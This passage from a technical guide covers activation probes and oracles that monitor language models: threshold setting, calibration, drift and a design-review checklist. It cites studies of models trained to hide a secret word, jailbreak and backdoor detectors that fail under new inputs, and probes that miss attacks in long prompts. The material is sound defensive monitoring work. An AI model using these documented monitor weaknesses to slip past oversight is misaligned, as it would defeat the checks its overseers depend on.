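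When a question fails, the cause may be the layer the activations came from rather than the question's wording. For Qwen3.6, accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway up the examined model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way up.

Forced choice requires someone to list the possible answers. This seriously limits an auditor searching for an unknown secret, but self-knowledge questions often have only two answers, "correct" and "incorrect". A builder can fit a threshold to the oracle's probabilities for those two words, as with a model's own YES and NO. The secret-word results don't show how well this would work, because recovering a stored word is a different task from predicting an error.

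### Blind spots that an oracle can learn

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the exact model it will examine can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version and another on the original model.

The effect was clearest in models that gave hints about their word and had no other data mixed into their training. The original model's oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. Counting close associates of the word as correct raised these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%, so the drop wasn't only because the oracles missed the exact word. All the oracles did worse on models trained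 to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between them were smaller.

Probes could still detect the hidden word inside the oracles that failed to output it. Bersia and Gaintseva trace the failure to changes in the oracles' middle and later layers, which turn the activations into an answer. The oracles plausibly learned to leave the word out because it influenced every activation in their training but was unrelated to the expected answers.

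If the same thing can happen with self-knowledge, an oracle trained on a model that is nearly always unsure might stop reporting uncertainty. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to repeat the checks after retraining an oracle on the monitored model, even when the questions stay the same.

### A positive control for each wording

A negative answer from an oracle means little until the same wording has worked on activations known to contain the information. For a question about which answer the model gave, the builder can test the wording on activations from just after the answer. For a question about whether the answer is correct, text alone can't supply the control, so a better choice is a set of labelled cases where a probe that has passed the text checks already separates right from wrong answers. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on those activations and the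 oracle's probability of "correct" has an AUROC of 0.52, the signal is present and the problem is in the wording or the oracle.

The control has to include both outcomes, because a question can work for "walk" and fail for "drive". The builder should also run two other tests with the same question. Giving the oracle activations from unrelated text shows its default answer, and giving it the original question as text, with no activations, shows how much it can guess by itself. Sixteen cases are too few for choosing between similar wordings, because a score of 11 out of 16 is compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 89%. As with layers, the builder should choose a wording on one set of cases and score it on another.

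Self-reports can have a similar control. The builder asks "Do you know the answer?" about questions whose answers appear in an article earlier in the prompt, and about invented people whom the model can't know. If a wording produces "Yes" for both groups, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" across them will show whether the problem is only an offset, meaning a general bias toward "Yes". Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because real questions fall between these two extremes. A result in English is also weak evidence about the same prompt in Chinese.

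## Setting the threshold and acting on the signal

A monitor needs a threshold for flagging cases, and the system around it needs a useful way to act on each flag. A probe, a self-report or an oracle may rank cases well enough to have a good AUROC, but that doesn't guarantee either one.

Suppose a monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.2 for known questions and another with a mean of 0 for unknown questions. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so the AUROC is about 0.80. The monitor flags every score below 0.6, halfway between the means. Then an edit to the prompt raises every score by 1. The table shows the effect on 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unknown.

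| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions flagged | 73 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Known questions flagged | 247 of 900 (27%) | 49 of 900 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | 23% | 41% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The monitor now misses 66 unknown questions instead of 27. Precision rises and AUROC stays the same, so neither metric reflects the extra misses. Raising the threshold to 1.6 restores the original performance.

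Precision also depends on the *base rate*, here the share of questions that are unknown. Before the edit, precision would be 73% if half of the questions were unknown, but less than 3% if only one in 100 were. A test set with equal numbers of known and unknown questions can therefore make a monitor look far more precise than it will be in use.

A strict limit on false flags lowers the catch rate sharply. To flag only 5% of known questions, this monitor would need a threshold of about −0.44, and it would then catch only 33% of the unknown ones. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured catch rates under a similar limit for monitors that combined activations with text features. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. One that predicted refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught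 72%. The actual false-alarm rates were only 0.7% and 2.4%, so slightly looser thresholds would have caught more.

Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can also be a mistake. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal probe to rank well specifically where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection worse. Comparing probes at the limit the monitor will use is safer.

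### Turning scores into probabilities

*Platt scaling* converts a score into a probability by fitting two numbers, a and b, to labelled cases that the probe didn't train on:

P(known) = σ(a × score + b)

This is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. In the example before the edit, the correct values are a = 1.2 and b = 1.48, so a score of 0.6 means a 90% chance that the model knows the answer. Fitting on equal numbers of known and unknown questions would give b = −0.72, and the same score would mean only a 50% chance. A builder who fits on balanced data can correct b by adding the logarithm of the real odds, here log(900/100) = 2.20.

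The prompt edit changes *b* from 1.48 to 0.28 and does not change *a*. Platt scaling can therefore correct an offset, but it can't improve the AUROC when *a* is positive. Villuri and colleagues found that Platt scaling did no better than a single fitted threshold on the YES-or-NO task with the large offset.

As with abstention, the costs of the two errors determine the threshold once the probabilities are calibrated. The monitor should flag a question when

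P(unknown) × cost of a miss > P(known) × cost of a false flag

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag, the monitor should flag any question with more than a 10% chance of being unknown, which puts the threshold at 0.6 in the example. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold drops to −1.23 and the monitor catches only 11% of unknown questions.

Google DeepMind used weights of this kind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave a weight of 50 to false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false flags on harmless cybersecurity questions. They picked the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. Their findings informed the probes Google deployed in Gemini.

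### How many labelled cases the threshold needs

A catch rate near 73%, measured on 100 unknown questions, has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Narrowing that to five points takes about 300 unknown questions. If one question in ten is unknown, the builder has to label about 3,000 random questions to find that many. The builder can find them faster by labelling more of the low-scoring questions, but then has to reweight the results to match ordinary traffic.

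A limit on false flags takes fewer labels. Suppose the builder scores m known questions and puts the threshold at the most suspicious score among them. The chance that the true false-flag rate still exceeds a limit α is then at most

(1 − α)^m

Gao calculates that a builder needs 59 known questions to keep that chance below 5% with a 5% limit, and 29 with a 10% limit. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% limit. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) likewise warns that 150 normal images cannot support a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

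The guarantee from the minimum number of known questions covers only false flags. With 59 known questions, the threshold in the example would typically fall near −1.1, where the monitor catches about 13% of unknown questions. With unlimited labels, it could catch 33% under the same limit on false flags.

The cases also have to be independent. Ten paraphrases of one question count as closer to one case than ten. Checking a conversation repeatedly raises the chance of a false flag. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns and the turns are independent, it will flag at least one turn in about 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations. When one flag stops a whole conversation, the builder should calibrate the threshold on the score of the most suspicious turn in each conversation.

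### What happens when the inputs change

All these calculations assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, then applied those thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. Across four models, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of the prompts in one collection of user prompts and 15% to 26% in another. They set each threshold using only 200 prompts, but estimated that chance alone would rarely produce a rate above 9%. The probe had also been trained on other prompts from the curated set, which may have made that set look unusually safe.

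Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% or less, but it also lowered the average share of attacks caught from 77–95% to 40–71%. The earlier figures had depended on flagging far more ordinary users than intended. The averages also don't show that the probe missed some attacks almost entirely. On one model, it caught only 0.2% of one kind of attack, despite an AUROC of 0.88 for that kind.

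Other kinds of detector have the same problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail that compares texts raised no alerts on 192 legitimate calibration cases for either of two models. With new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of hidden backdoors whose average score on clean inputs ranged from 0.68 for summarisation to 0.83 for GSM8K. It still ranked cases well on summarisation (AUROC 0.874), the harder task, so the signal was still useful there even though the right threshold was different.

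Changing the threshold won't always help. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over all tokens. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, where averaging dilutes a few suspicious tokens. It wrongly flagged only 0.5% of ordinary long prompts, so checking only for false flags would not have revealed the failure. Taking the maximum of a moving average cut the misses on long prompts to 1.7% but raised false flags there to 13.6%. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3.0% and wrongly flagged 1.2%.

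The clearest example for self-knowledge comes from work on unanswerable questions, in which Kamiński and colleagues built a *gate*, a rule that uses a probe's probability to decide whether the model answers or abstains. They trained and calibrated each probe on different kinds of question from those it would judge. In the two models they examined closely, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of maths problems and on no SQuAD questions, although half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable. The probes still ranked questions better than chance within seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

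Across the four models tested, this gate led to the right behaviour on 52% to 61% of questions, against 32% to 43% without it. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure did better, at 58% to 66%. Kamiński and colleagues tried nine thresholds, each shared by all datasets, and none matched the instruction. A shared threshold can't suit both a dataset that needs fewer flags and one that needs more, so the builder should set a threshold for each task, and for each prompt too, because offsets also differ between phrasings.

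### Noticing drift

Users and their questions change after launch, and the builder rarely learns which answers were wrong. The builder can track the average score and the share of questions flagged without labels. Checking a random sample of *unflagged* answers requires labels, but it is the only direct way to count misses. The table applies all three checks to the example under two kinds of drift. In the first, every score rises by 1. In the second, scores rise by only 0.3, while the share of unknown questions grows from 10% to 31%.

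| | At launch | Scores rise by 1 | Scores rise by 0.3, more unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.08 | 2.08 | 1.13 |
| Share of questions flagged | 32% | 8% | 32% |
| Unknown questions among the unflagged | 4% | 7% | 18% |
| Unknown questions caught | 73% | 34% | 62% |

The flag rate over a hundred questions is enough to detect the first drift. An audit would be slower, because 200 unflagged answers would contain about 14 errors instead of eight, and chance could produce much of that difference. The second drift barely affects the average score or the flag rate, but an audit of 100 unflagged answers would find about 18 errors instead of four. A builder therefore needs to track the flag rate and audit unflagged answers.

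Flag rates also vary with the type of text. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that a threshold set to flag general text 10% of the time flagged number-heavy answers 3.8% of the time and chat instructions 12.7% of the time. Comparing flag rates within each task avoids mistaking a change in the mix of tasks for a change in the monitor.

Rerunning a fixed set of labelled questions helps the builder find the cause. If the scores on that set have changed, the model or the prompt has changed. If the scores are the same, the users' questions have probably changed.

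Rerunning the set matters most after further training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained safety probes on two models, updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, did so in 1% to 3%. Detection at a strict threshold could fall by more than the AUROC. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 across all updates, while the share of those requests caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell by 0.087.

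The signal usually survived the updates, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. AUROC measures ranking, so a builder still needs to check the threshold after the repair. None of these probes measured self-knowledge, so a builder would also have to test whether self-knowledge probes are as fragile.

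### When the monitor cannot judge

A monitor with only two outputs, "flag" and "no flag", has no way to signal that it isn't working. It needs a third output, "cannot judge", for at least these situations:

- The builder has too few independent labelled cases to set a threshold.
- The question belongs to a task, language or length that the tests didn't cover, or to a task on which the probe was no better than chance.
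- The readout failed, for example because the system couldn't find the exact answer in the reply.
- Someone has changed the model or the prompt since the last check.

Gao applied the first rule to an agent that operates a web application. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than even a 10% limit requires. The system therefore set no threshold and so raised no false alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention rather than a perfect score.

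Gao's rules didn't catch every problem. In a test of agents that read planted malicious instructions, 100 independent cases were enough to set thresholds for a 10% limit on false alarms, but the actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the probability of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. Having enough labels doesn't make a threshold reliable when the labeled cases differ from the ones it is used on.

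An uncertain score is different because the monitor is working but the case is close. Kramár and colleagues sent such cases, about 8% of prompts, to a larger language model. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or the larger model alone, though with wide margins of error. For a question about a missing fact, the system might instead look up the answer or ask a person.

### A gate that detected well and helped little

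Kamiński and colleagues also tested a gate in the conversations where a user reveals a task one piece at a time. They trained its probe on other conversations from the same set. When the estimated probability of missing information reached 0.5, the model had to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. A simulated user then revealed a new fact or said there were no further details.

The gate detected missing information well. It fired on 68% to 90% of the turns that lacked information. Of the turns it fired on, 74% to 88% lacked information, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that fired equally often at random. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

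| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate with the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Prompt that restates the user's messages before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |

The probe gate came within 0.08 of a gate that used the true labels in every model, so a better probe could have added little. But the probe gate did better than no gate in only two models, made Qwen worse, and never beat the restating prompt.

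One reason is that answering too early, the error the gate prevented, did little harm. When the missing fact arrived, the model usually revised its answer, as it did in the muffin conversation. Conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as those without one, and the rates differed by at most 0.04 in any model.

The models also asked poor questions. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that none of the remaining facts could answer. For Qwen, even perfectly timed questions lowered the success rate. Randomly timed questions did far more damage, so timing still mattered, but good timing only limited the harm from asking, which brought little benefit.

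A gate that kept the model asking questions until the user had nothing left to reveal achieved success rates of 0.719 to 0.915, outperforming the true-label gate in all four models. It isn't practical because it requires knowing how many facts remain, but its results suggest that the models benefited from more information than the labels defined as sufficient.

Kamiński and colleagues also tried a cost-based threshold, without consistent improvement. Gemma's success rate fell from 0.584 to 0.407. Their formula implies that when information is missing, asking is worth 0.9 of a correct answer more than answering. But in the experiment, a gate with perfect timing changed the success rate by between −0.04 and +0.15. A cost-based threshold needs an accurate estimate of what the action achieves.

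The simulated user never misunderstood a question, so any method that asks questions might do worse in real conversations. A stronger model might also ask better questions. But before training a probe, any builder can test the gate with true labels by hand-labelling some cases and acting on those labels. If acting on the true labels doesn't help, no probe will make the action worthwhile.

### A checklist for a design review

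The order puts first the checks that could make the later ones unnecessary.

| Step | Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the planned action with hand-made labels, and compare it with a simple prompt | Even a perfect detector wouldn't improve the outcome |
| 2 | Define the label from the action, and test confident errors separately | The probe detects confidence or recall instead of correctness |
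| 3 | Choose the token, layer and classifier on data outside the final test | The best of many attempts looks better than it is |
| 4 | Compare the probe with the question and answer text, another model's activations and the model's own output scores | The probe reads the topic or the wording, or adds nothing to cheaper signals |
| 5 | Hold out whole families of tasks, and include harder and longer inputs | The probe falls to chance or ranks cases backwards on new questions |
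| 6 | Vary the prompt's wording, answer labels and option order | An edit shifts the scores or reverses them |
| 7 | Set each threshold on real traffic for that task and prompt, counting one flag per conversation if one flag stops it | Curated examples or repeated checks lead to far more false flags than planned |
| 8 | Count the independent labelled cases behind each threshold | Chance decides where the threshold falls |
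| 9 | Report the catch rate, false-flag rate and precision at the expected base rate, for each group of cases | A good average hides a group that the monitor misses entirely |
| 10 | Specify when the monitor must output "cannot judge", and what the system does then | Users take a missing flag as approval |
| 11 | Track scores and flag rates by task, and audit unflagged answers | Performance declines as users' questions change |
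| 12 | Rerun a fixed labelled set after every change to the model or prompt | The old direction or threshold no longer fits |
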